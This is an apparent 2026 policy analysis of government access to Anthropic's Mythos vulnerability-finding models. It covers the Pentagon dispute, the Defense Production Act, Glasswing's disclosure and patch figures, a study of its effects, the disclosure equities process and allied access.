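The day after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. By late April agencies across the government were "clamoring" for the model, according to Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic*. The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was already using it while the Pentagon's lawyers were defending Anthropic's exclusion.

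Civilian agencies had a different problem. Their technology leaders had no clear direction on how to get the model or use it on their networks, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 10 June in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption*. CISA obtained full access to Mythos Preview at about that time and was still waiting for guidance a week later, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. The first private partners had received the model nine weeks before CISA.

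The delay had a downside. In mid-June iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems* reported that it was unclear whether attackers could have exploited the flaws immediately. But classified systems hold some of the government's most closely guarded information, and their owners would want to find the flaws before a foreign intelligence service does.

Later that month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points to the White House, presumably meaning the June export order, while the story's original web address links the loss to the supply-chain dispute. Under either explanation, the government's measures cut off its own staff's access.

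Lin saw the government's interest in Mythos as evidence that it did not really fear sabotage. The Pentagon could answer that using a model to search for flaws is much safer than using it to help run a military operation, because people can check each flaw before acting on it. This distinction is sensible, but the Pentagon did not make it in March, when it told offices to remove Anthropic's products from all of its systems, including those that only looked for bugs.

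### The April workarounds and Memorandum 11

On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials, including chief of staff Susie Wiles. According to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026), an official stressed at the time that the government would need a period of technical evaluation before using any new technology.

By the end of the month the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the designation and adopt new Anthropic models, including Mythos. One of Axios's sources called it a way to "save face and bring em back in". Officials held "table reads" with companies to review possible guidance that would have softened the White House budget office's directive against using Anthropic. Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept using Claude under an older agreement that both sides thought too restrictive, but did not get the latest versions.

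The guidance could have helped a civilian agency that only wanted permission to buy, but it would not have settled the argument over autonomous weapons and surveillance. By then, OpenAI and Google had signed "all lawful purposes" agreements for classified work, and both companies claimed their deals respected the same two limits Anthropic wanted. If they are right, better drafting might have prevented much of the dispute, though the Pentagon may read those agreements differently.

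On 5 June, three days after the executive order on frontier models, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on AI in the national security agencies. According to Forrest's summary, the memorandum makes it government policy to "accelerate the development and use of AI for national security applications" and to avoid hindering innovation. It lists benefits such as protecting troops and conducting precise operations that harm fewer civilians.

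That policy favours buying, but it does not specify whether officials should accept Anthropic's terms or how they should connect Mythos to a sensitive network. Agencies still lacked clear guidance after the policy appeared. The policy also did not end Anthropic's exclusion, which the Pentagon kept defending in court all summer.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided how far the act applies to an AI developer. That probably depends on what the government orders.

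The act's main tool is the priority order, which lets the government make a company accept a contract and fill it before its other orders. The government pays for what it receives. The Commerce Department's rules normally give the company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject the order. Wilful disobedience is a crime, though the maximum penalty in the act is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

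A company may reject an order if the buyer will not meet the company's "regularly established terms of sale", if the company does not supply the item or perform the service, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.

A priority order for Mythos 5 on the terms other customers get would probably be valid, since Anthropic sells the model at a published price. These orders are meant for shortages, such as the lack of computing power that reportedly worried the White House in April.

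Hegseth wanted Claude without the two restrictions. Anthropic could reply that they were among its regular terms, because every version of its policy for the Pentagon had contained them. The government could argue that Congress did not mean to let a supplier's conditions limit national defence. Anthropic has the better argument under the Commerce Department's current rules, but the government could amend them.

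**Changes to the model.** The government could probably order a version without cyber safeguards, because Anthropic already supplies one to vetted customers. Retraining Claude to do what it now refuses would be a new service. The best precedent for ordering one is from March 2020, when Trump used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which were not part of its business. But General Motors was already preparing to make them and did not challenge the order in court. Anthropic would probably also argue that the First Amendment protects its choices about how Claude answers, a largely untested claim.

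Claude already runs on classified systems, so an order for another copy managed the same way would resemble existing business. An order to hand over the weights for officials to keep and retrain would be much closer to a seizure. The 1950 act originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse. In *Youngstown* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. The government would also owe fair compensation, which could be many billions of dollars for a frontier model.

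The act also lets the government demand information. In 2023 President Biden issued an order using this power to require developers of the largest models to report on their training, safety tests and protection of weights. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Critics had argued that it was open to challenge because Congress intended the power for studying the defence industry, not for continuing regulation. A demand for information is still less intrusive than an order to change a model, and it could reveal strong unreleased models that a developer does not have to mention under Executive Order 14409.

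Congress has to renew the act's main powers every few years, so officials should check that they are in force before threatening to use them. It is also strange to compel a supplier that the government distrusts. Lin noted that Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. A company can be both, but a government that fears a supplier might poison its models has little to gain from forcing that supplier to build another one.

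### Public ownership

Another suggestion is for the government to own part of the developers. The US government set a precedent in August 2025, when it took about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. A stake in an AI company would give taxpayers a share of the profits. It would not by itself entitle an agency to use a model or change the contract terms, and the Intel stake came without a seat on the board. Owning a stake would also create a conflict of interest, because the government would profit from one developer while reviewing its rivals' models.

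### Comparing the three routes

| | Ordinary contract | Exclusion | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | The current model, later versions and technical help, for agreed uses | No model, but independence from a supplier it distrusts | Priority access to existing products; probably not retrained models or weights |
| Speed | Nine weeks from the launch of Glasswing for CISA; much longer if the supplier needs a security clearance | Four days from Hegseth's post to the signed designation; up to 180 days for removal | 10 or 15 working days for the company's answer, and longer if it sues |
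| Legal risk | Low | High: Lin set aside one designation, and a divided court upheld the other | Modest for a product already on sale; high for anything else |
| Effect on disclosure | Good, if officials do not use what they learn against the company | Discourages public criticism and frank talk about a model's limits | Discourages a developer from revealing or selling its strongest model |

Other developers may conclude from Anthropic's case that it is safer to sign a contract and stay silent about their models' safety problems. This effect on disclosure deserves more weight than it got in 2026. Amodei had warned the Pentagon, a customer, that his own company's product, Claude, was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. In his memorandum, Michael then cited Anthropic's insistence on this point, and its statements to the press, as evidence of risk.

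Anthropic still publicised what Mythos could do five weeks after the designation, having briefed officials first. But it could afford to fight in two courts, even though it estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would find it much harder to speak up.

Compulsion also discourages disclosure by favouring developers that keep their best models to themselves. Items a company makes only for its own use are exempt, but once a developer supplies a model to fifty partners, the government can order it. A developer that expects such orders has a reason to delay programmes like Glasswing, or to tell officials less about what it is training.

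An ordinary contract is therefore usually the best choice. The agency should buy from at least two developers, so that a dispute with one does not leave it without a tool, and each contract should require notice before either side withdraws. If the agency and a developer cannot agree on uses, the agency can stop buying. Lawfare argues that ordinary procurement powers already allow this. The government should reserve the supply-chain statutes for cases where it has specific evidence of sabotage by a supplier, and priority orders for emergencies in which a developer has the model but not enough computing power for everyone who needs it.

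## Getting software repaired before attackers have similar models

A government that contracts for a restricted-access model can find software flaws much faster than people can fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source software and knew of patches for 629. Attackers who get a comparable model can look for the rest, so the value of defenders' early access depends mostly on how quickly software gets repaired.

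### One flaw, from discovery to installation

wolfSSL is a code library that encrypts connections on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it and built an exploit that forged certificates, the digital credentials that let a device recognise a website. According to Anthropic, an attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked perfectly legitimate. The library's maintainers had patched the flaw by late May.

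The model's findings are unproven at first. A person has to reproduce each problem, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. Anthropic has brought in six outside security firms to do this, and describes human review as the step that limits the whole process.

Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost of validation by multiplying the number of candidates by the hours each one takes to review and the reviewer's hourly pay. A model that produces candidates at almost no cost increases their number but may not reduce the hours per candidate or the hourly pay. In early November, the outside firms had not yet reviewed 31,590 of Anthropic's candidates. If we assume each takes four hours, one person working full time would need about 63 years to review them all.

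The next step is private disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers about a flaw and gives them time to prepare a patch before publishing anything. Maintainers had responded to 71 per cent of Anthropic's reports by November. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched. Models can also draft patches. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the security firms 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so a person still has to check them.

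The last two steps, distribution and installation, are slow for a library like wolfSSL. Manufacturers build it into their products, so a repaired library doesn't protect an office router until the router's maker ships new firmware and somebody installs it. In the meantime, an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what the patch fixed. AI models that write exploits well make this faster.

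### What Glasswing has found and what people have fixed

Anthropic publishes figures for two separate efforts. Glasswing's partners mostly search their own software for vulnerabilities, while Anthropic searches open-source software. The partner figures below come from The Hacker News's report on Anthropic's October announcement, and the open-source figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

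| Stage | Glasswing partners, April to July | Anthropic's open-source search, to 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Not given | 37,966 |
| Confirmed | At least 129,000 | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | Not given | 5,087, of which 3,225 went directly, without the firms' review |
| Patched | Not given | 629 |

The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That estimate is hard to assess without knowing which partners answered. More than 33,000 of the confirmed flaws, counting those in open-source software, had been rated high or critical severity. The partner figures do not measure how many flaws were repaired.

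The share of flaws patched in the open-source search has risen slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6 per cent, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November the share had reached 12 per cent. Companies repairing their own code can go much faster. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

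The security writer Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious and objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, counted only 217 fixes and called the results "a staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That count became the main finding of *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

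The figure of 217 is too low because it counts entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which withholds the details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, had tracked 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and vendors usually publish a flaw together with its fix.

Garrity also noted that the ledger now marks more than 1,600 entries as duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, but Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first.

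His evidence from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is more damaging. Of 34 reports from Anthropic's new open-source scanner, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Anthropic advertises 94 per cent accuracy, but that figure is for findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes real bugs that maintainers will probably never fix. Unreviewed reports can evidently be much less accurate, and they leave the checking to maintainers, who have the least time for it.

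Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, which Garrity sees as a reason to doubt the alarm about Mythos. But a successful programme would also keep this number low, since its purpose is to remove flaws before attackers use them, so we can't tell from the number alone whether the alarm is justified.

### The November study

The best evidence on whether early access helped is the study by Mosk, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* Its data cover all 176,384 flaws published in the international CVE list between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 that appear only in China's national database. Mosk compares 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic, and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after it. He estimates

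log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (Glasswing firm after access) + error,

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products published that month. The firm effect absorbs each firm's usual level and the month effect absorbs anything that changed for everyone. β is the remaining difference for Glasswing firms.

The estimate of β is 0.784 (standard error 0.206), which corresponds to an increase of about 120 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 46 to 228 per cent. High-impact flaws rose most, by about 150 per cent. The firms do not seem to have been working through a backlog of old reports, because the median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22.

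The equation may exaggerate the Glasswing effect because log(1 + N) understates proportional growth in very small numbers. Before the launch, the average Chinese firm published fewer than one flaw a month, against 29 for a Glasswing firm, so the equation would have shown an effect even if disclosures had doubled everywhere. Mosk also ran a Poisson regression, which avoids this problem, and found a larger increase of about 210 per cent. A test that set the launch date one year earlier found no effect.

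Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the increase is only about 40 per cent, and the ordinary confidence interval just includes zero. This comparison ends in May because some of those firms may have joined Glasswing in June. The increase relative to Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months, so the short window may explain much of the difference between the two estimates.

The causal claim fits less well with who found the flaws. The firms' own teams went from finding about 4 flaws per firm each month to 32, but this accounts for only a third of the total rise, or two-fifths on a generous count. Reports from outside researchers, who did not have Mythos, roughly tripled. Most of that increase came from people with no credited finds in 2024, who may well have been using public AI models. If these newcomers favoured well-known American products over Chinese routers, the 120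 per cent figure includes their work as well as the effect of Mythos.

After the launch, established outside researchers shifted their attention to other firms' code. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other firms outside China. Restricted access may therefore have helped some companies that never received the model, although the monthly estimates are imprecise and part of the decline may have begun earlier.

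Mosk finds no sign that vendors became slower at repairing flaws. He looked at 658 flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors, and could rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to ship a fix. But his data cover only disclosed flaws. The 13 firms published about 470 extra flaws a month, while Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in their first month. Even allowing for the different groups, many flaws had probably been found but not yet disclosed.

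The share of Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4 per cent. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share fell because the firms published many more flaws that nobody was attacking. With so few attacks, the data can rule out a doubling but not a moderate rise or fall. Mosk calls the decline suggestive. He does not observe whether anybody installed the patches.

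### How many flaws are still open when the head start ends

Mosk cites an estimate by Britain's AISI that two leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. AISI's December comparison fits that range, since it found Kimi K3.1 Pro about equal to Mythos 5 six months after Mythos 5 came out. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

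Mythos Preview's launch on 7 April is a reasonable date from which to count the head start, although some partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The head start ends on 7 August if the lag is four months and on 7 November if it is seven. The table below also shows 8 December, when AISI published its comparison.

Anthropic's open-source figures allow a rough calculation. On 22 May, 1,499 reported flaws had no known patch. Over the next 164 days Anthropic reported a net 3,491 more, or 21.3 a day, and learned of 532 patches, or 3.2 a day. If both rates are constant and *m* is a multiple of the actual repair rate, the number still open *t* days after 22 May is

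1,499 + (21.3 − 3.2*m*) × *t*.

| Repair rate | Open on 7 August | Open on 7 November | Open on 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rate | 2,900 | 4,500 | 5,100 |
| Twice as fast | 2,600 | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| Five times as fast | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,500 |
| Ten times as fast | 600 | 0 | 0 |

Maintainers would have to repair flaws more than six times as fast to stop the backlog from growing. Doubling the repair rate would be hard for volunteers, and it would close only about 550 more flaws by early November.

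The table overstates the problem in some ways. Some reports are wrong, Anthropic misses some patches, and attackers exploit only about 1 per cent of published flaws within three months, which would be 45 of the 4,500. But that rate comes from a period when writing exploits required scarce experts, and it could rise once attackers have capable models.

The repair figure is too optimistic in other ways, because it leaves out the partners' flaws and any flaws Anthropic has not yet reported. Anthropic could improve the figure by reporting fewer flaws, which would make nobody safer because the flaws would still be there. The figure also counts a patch as a repair even if no one has installed it.

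More than a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger duplicate its other findings, which suggests that repeated searches by similar models often find the same flaws. A rival model will not find exactly the same ones, however.

### Shorter deadlines for disclosure

Anthropic follows the industry's usual 90-day limit, after which it may publish a flaw even if nobody has patched it. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the limit to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027. The target for a flaw already under attack is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can get 14 more days, or seven more for a flaw under attack. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details.

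The case for the change is that secrecy protects users for less time once attackers have similar models. A public warning also lets a company switch off a vulnerable feature while it waits for a patch, and a deadline makes it harder for a vendor to ignore the report.

The danger is software whose maintainers don't reply. In November, 1,452 of Anthropic's reports had received no response. Under the new policy, Anthropic will try an outside coordinator after 15 days of silence, then publish the flaw when the 30 days run out. If the software is an abandoned but widely used library, attackers would learn of the flaw while users had no patch. Governments could pay engineers to take over such cases before the deadline. This would cost little compared with most cyber spending, but the engineers would need to be under contract before the reports arrive.

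### Clearinghouse, directives and help for small operators

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that Executive Order 14409 provides for, could save maintainers a lot of work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all search widely used open-source software, so one volunteer may receive a report of the same flaw from each company in a different format. A central office could merge these reports, prioritize the flaws that affect the most systems and agree on a pace with each project. It would need engineers and money to review or write patches. It would also hold a list of unrepaired flaws that foreign intelligence services would want, so it should delete the technical details once the maintainers have them and the patch is out.

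The federal government can order repairs on its own networks. A 2014 law lets the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, issue binding directives to civilian agencies. These directives don't apply to private companies or to the military's and intelligence agencies' own systems. A 2021 directive told agencies to fix every flaw on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, normally within two weeks for new ones.

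That trigger is a poor fit for Glasswing, which exists to find flaws before anyone exploits them. A deadline that starts with the first attack would have covered at most two of the 442 flaws that Garrity tracked. CISA could instead start the deadline when a vendor releases a patch for a critical flaw that AI found. Agencies would reasonably object that rushed updates break things. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, now a Glasswing partner, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A short deadline should therefore leave time to test the update on a few machines first.

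Section 2 of the order also offers rural hospitals help with getting covered models, but a hospital's main difficulty is getting its software fixed. It usually can't alter a scanner's software itself, so it has to wait for the manufacturer's update, and installing that update may mean taking its only scanner out of service. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new connected medical devices to plan for security updates, but the rule doesn't cover many older devices. Money for replacing unsupported equipment, or for a shared technician who installs updates at ten hospitals, would probably help more than access to Mythos. The same is true of small water utilities.

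### Financial supervisors

Officials focused on banks first, partly because a successful attack on one can spread through the payment system. In April Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned the heads of the largest American banks about the risks of Anthropic's new model. As Mosk recounts, the Bank of England's governor warned that the model could "crack the whole cyber risk world open", and the Bank said it was testing the risks AI posed to the financial system.

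A meeting like this can prompt a bank's board to act sooner than a new regulation would. But JPMorganChase was the only bank among Glasswing's named partners, so most banks were hearing about a tool they could not use. Banks also buy much of their software, so even a bank that acts on the warning depends on its suppliers to repair those products.

Supervisors can do more than issue warnings. American regulators can examine many of the technology companies that serve banks, and since 2022 banks have had to report serious computer incidents to them within 36 hours. Examiners could also ask a bank how many critical patches it has yet to install and how old the oldest is. In the European Union, the largest financial firms must undergo a simulated attack at least once every three years. Three years is too long given the pace of improvement AISI has measured. Supervisors could keep the full exercise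 and add a smaller test each time publicly available models improve markedly.

Repairing software also blocks only some of the ways into a bank. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that attackers got in through a software flaw in 20 per cent of breaches and through stolen credentials in 22 per cent. A supervisor that looked only at patching would miss the breaches involving stolen credentials.

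### When the government would rather keep a flaw

The US government does not always want a flaw repaired. An intelligence agency that knows of a zero-day in a foreign ministry's email system can use it to read the ministry's messages. The government decides whether to tell the vendor about such a flaw or keep it secret through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter dates from 2017.

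An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it for review and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. Other agencies, including those responsible for commerce, diplomacy and homeland security, have five business days to agree or object. If they cannot reach consensus, a review board votes. The members weigh how many people depend on the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for intelligence or law enforcement. If they keep the flaw secret, they reconsider the decision at least once a year. The NSA, which benefits most from keeping flaws secret, also serves as the secretariat for the process.

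The procedure was designed for small numbers of flaws. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 through it, fewer than Anthropic reported every two days, on average, this summer and autumn. The NSA has been using Mythos since April. If the agency finds flaws at a rate close to the partners', the board, which debates each flaw individually, will immediately fall behind.

AI also weakens the main argument for keeping software flaws secret. In 2017 the research organisation RAND estimated that outsiders would independently find about 5.7 per cent of a stockpile of zero-days in a year. At that rate an agency could keep a flaw secret for years with little risk to Americans who used the same product. With comparable models available to anyone within months, a criminal could soon find the same flaw that the NSA found with Mythos. A government could reasonably decide to report flaws that AI finds in widely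 used products to the vendor by default, with exceptions only for a specific and urgent operation.

If the NSA helps to run the clearinghouse, the conflict becomes worse. The agency has useful expertise, since it knows which flaws foreign hackers are looking for. But it would also see companies' unrepaired flaws and could use them in its own operations until the patches arrived. The 2017 charter offers little protection, because it exempts flaws that come from outside researchers and are meant for quick disclosure. An agency could stay within the exemption, pass on every report promptly and still exploit a flaw before it was patched.

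China requires vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, and forbids sharing the details with most organisations abroad. Western security researchers have long suspected that the country's hackers benefit. European companies and open-source maintainers would have similar suspicions about an American office with NSA staff, and could withhold their reports from it.

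CISA or another civilian agency should therefore hold the reports. The NSA could send warnings about what attackers are doing without seeing other organizations' unrepaired flaws. If the NSA needs to see a particular flaw, the clearinghouse should record who looked and when, and a written rule should bar the NSA from using anything it learns for its own operations. An inspector general could check the records, and Congress could see the results without learning about any individual flaw.

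## What governments outside the United States can do

A hospital in Lyon runs much the same operating systems and encryption libraries as one in Ohio. But the French government has little authority over the American companies whose models can find flaws in that software, and none over the officials in Washington who influence which foreigners those companies serve. Several governments in this position asked for access to Mythos in 2026, with very different results. Governments can also set conditions for companies that sell in their markets, or run a Chinese model that anyone can download.

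### Who received restricted models abroad

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to Britain's AISI in April. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), no other government body outside the United States received it for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the launch. Ministers learned from them how capable the model was, but the findings did not fix anything at British banks, which had no access to the model. About six weeks after the launch, the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, said Anthropic was willing to let the banks try it, but that this had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the US administration", according to iTnews' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model*. If he was right, the US government was delaying access for foreign customers weeks before it issued any export order.

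Japan had more success with the same officials. PixelMind AI's *Japan's Megabanks Get Anthropic's Claude Mythos After US Treasury Brokers Sovereign Access* reports that Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in Tokyo on 13 May and said that week that Japan would have Mythos within two weeks. The article calls this access for the state, but the recipients seem to have been the country's three largest banks, MUFG, Mizuho and Sumitomo Mitsui. An American cabinet member was therefore arranging access to a private company's product for one ally's banks while another ally's banks waited, and nobody has published criteria that would explain the difference.

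The European Union waited longest for access. When Politico asked eight European cybersecurity authorities in April, only Germany's BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. BSI president Claudia Plattner said her agency had learned how the model worked from its developers but had not been able to test it, according to *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May to ask for it, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Glasswing.

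ENISA had only an invitation in June, though early reports counted it as a member. The two sides were still negotiating conditions, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 around 10 September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that the agency may use the model only for defence and did not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

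OpenAI moved faster. In April, a week after it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, it began briefing Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so that they could be vetted and sign up, Axios reported. ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

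Most foreign recipients of Mythos joined in the expansion of 2 June. Anthropic did not name the roughly 150 new organisations or the more than 15 countries where they were based. The Bridge Chronicle's *India Gets Access to Anthropic's Mythos Model, Amid Rising Cybersecurity Demand* relays a Financial Times list of 14 countries. Eight are in Europe: Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium, Spain, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland. The others are India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and Canada. The South Korean groups Samsung and SK were reportedly among the recipients, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026).

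| | Who asked | Who received what | On whose approval | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI, which already worked with Anthropic; banks | AISI: Mythos Preview in April, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1 before its release | Anthropic for AISI; apparently the US administration for banks | Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 |
| European Union | The Commission and members of the Parliament | ENISA: Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September | The developers; any US role is unclear | The terms, and which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA has |
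| Germany | The BSI held talks in April | Unnamed organisations, in the June expansion | Anthropic, after working with the US government | Whether the BSI is among them |
| Japan | Unclear; the finance minister announced the access | Three large banks, promised for late May | The US Treasury secretary conveyed it | The terms, and whether any state body also has access |
| India | Unclear | Unnamed organisations, in the June expansion | Anthropic, after working with the US government | Who the recipients are |
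| China | Anthropic's terms exclude Chinese companies | No official access; China has strong open models | None | How much Chinese developers learned from American models |

The last entry is the subject of an ongoing dispute. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued an advisory accusing China-based companies of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies (NSA, 2026). Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, does not require access to the restricted version.

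### What the June cutoff did abroad

The American export order of 12 June, ten days after the expansion, ended access to Fable 5 for all foreign members of the public and to Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners abroad. It is unclear how many foreign partners had started using Mythos 5 in the three days since its release, or whether they could go back to Mythos Preview.

German Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said his country needed to help shape advanced AI, or "we could very quickly find ourselves among the victims", according to DPA's *Minister* (2026). osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk* reported that Konstantin von Notz of the opposition Greens called the American approach "extremely short-sighted", and that Johannes Schätzl of the governing Social Democrats wanted a stronger BSI that could analyse such models independently. The European Commission also criticised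 the US block on AI models, according to stol.it's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*.

The leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met at Evian in France that month. President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were both there, which made it a good opportunity to object. But according to RUSI, the European leaders who met them did not discuss the order, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive. News did emerge that the White House and Anthropic were working bilaterally on a way to rate the severity of flaws in AI models.

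On 22 June the heads of six Five Eyes cyber agencies jointly warned in NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. They wrote that "The timeline is not years, it is months," and told defenders to use AI. The NSA and CISA signed this advice while the US government was barring citizens of the other four countries from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The statement does not mention the ban or any plan to give allies access.

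Four days later the United States allowed Mythos 5 back, but only for American organisations. OpenAI began its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol the same day, also for the United States only, as Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported. During the 13-day preview, approved American customers could look for flaws before attackers had the model, whereas a foreign bank got it only on the day of general release, along with everyone else.

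When the export controls were lifted on 30 June, Fable 5 returned worldwide, but Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved American organisations. On 1 July the Commission said that ENISA's invitation "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA waited ten more weeks. Europe may have caused some of that delay, because the two sides spent months arguing about the nature and scope of the access.

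ENISA started testing 93 days after the release of Mythos 5. Another 89 days later, AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well. ENISA therefore missed roughly half of Mythos 5's head start.

The main policy result in Europe was the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July. In it, the Commission promises a "Blueprint" for access by the end of the year, including guidance on what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws a model. The plan has no legal force because the Commission proposed no new law with it, as The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports.

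### Whether Washington should hold models back from allies

American officials have a reasonable case for caution, because every new customer adds accounts that could leak, and a model's answers can help train a Chinese rival. One administration official also wanted government systems better defended before Mythos came back, an understandable priority for a government.

Allies reply that everyone uses the same software. *Anthropic Embargo* (2026), a statement from the German internet industry association eco, describes powerful models as security tools that help analyse vulnerabilities and detect attacks sooner. Von Notz argued that withholding them endangers IT security worldwide and will reduce demand for American products.

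The allies' argument is somewhat overstated. Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation had Mythos from the first day, so much of the software European governments depend on was already being searched for flaws. A Windows patch protects a ministry in Berlin as well as one in Washington, once the ministry installs it. The gaps are in software written by non-American companies and in how each organisation has set up its own network. Siemens, for example, is mainly responsible for finding flaws in its industrial controllers, which American factories also use. Anthropic's June expansion was aimed at the software gap, because many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations rely on.

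The risk of distillation is a poor reason to refuse ENISA, a known public agency that has agreed to use the model only for defence. Delaying access for allies also did little to preserve a lead over China, given how soon Kimi caught up. A two-week preview for American defenders seems defensible if officials can show a need for it, but three months is too long when the whole head start lasts about six months.

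### What each option costs and how soon it helps

| Option | Main cost | How soon it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate access | Staff time and usage fees; the developer may learn about the government's weak points | About a week for ENISA with GPT-6 Astra; over three months with Mythos 5 |
| Offer testing expertise | Large and lasting: Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 | Years to build, then days for each model |
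| Set market conditions | Developers may delay or avoid the market; friction with Washington | Slowly: the EU passed its AI Act in 2024 and could enforce these rules from August 2026 |
| Share findings with allies | Little money, but developers must agree to the sharing | Days, once one ally has access |
| Build a frontier model | Hundreds of billions of euros, by the Commission's estimate | Years |
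| Run an open model | Computers and skilled staff | At once, with a model some months behind the best |
| Prepare without access | Modest for passwords and patching, high for replacing old equipment | Days for some measures, years for others |

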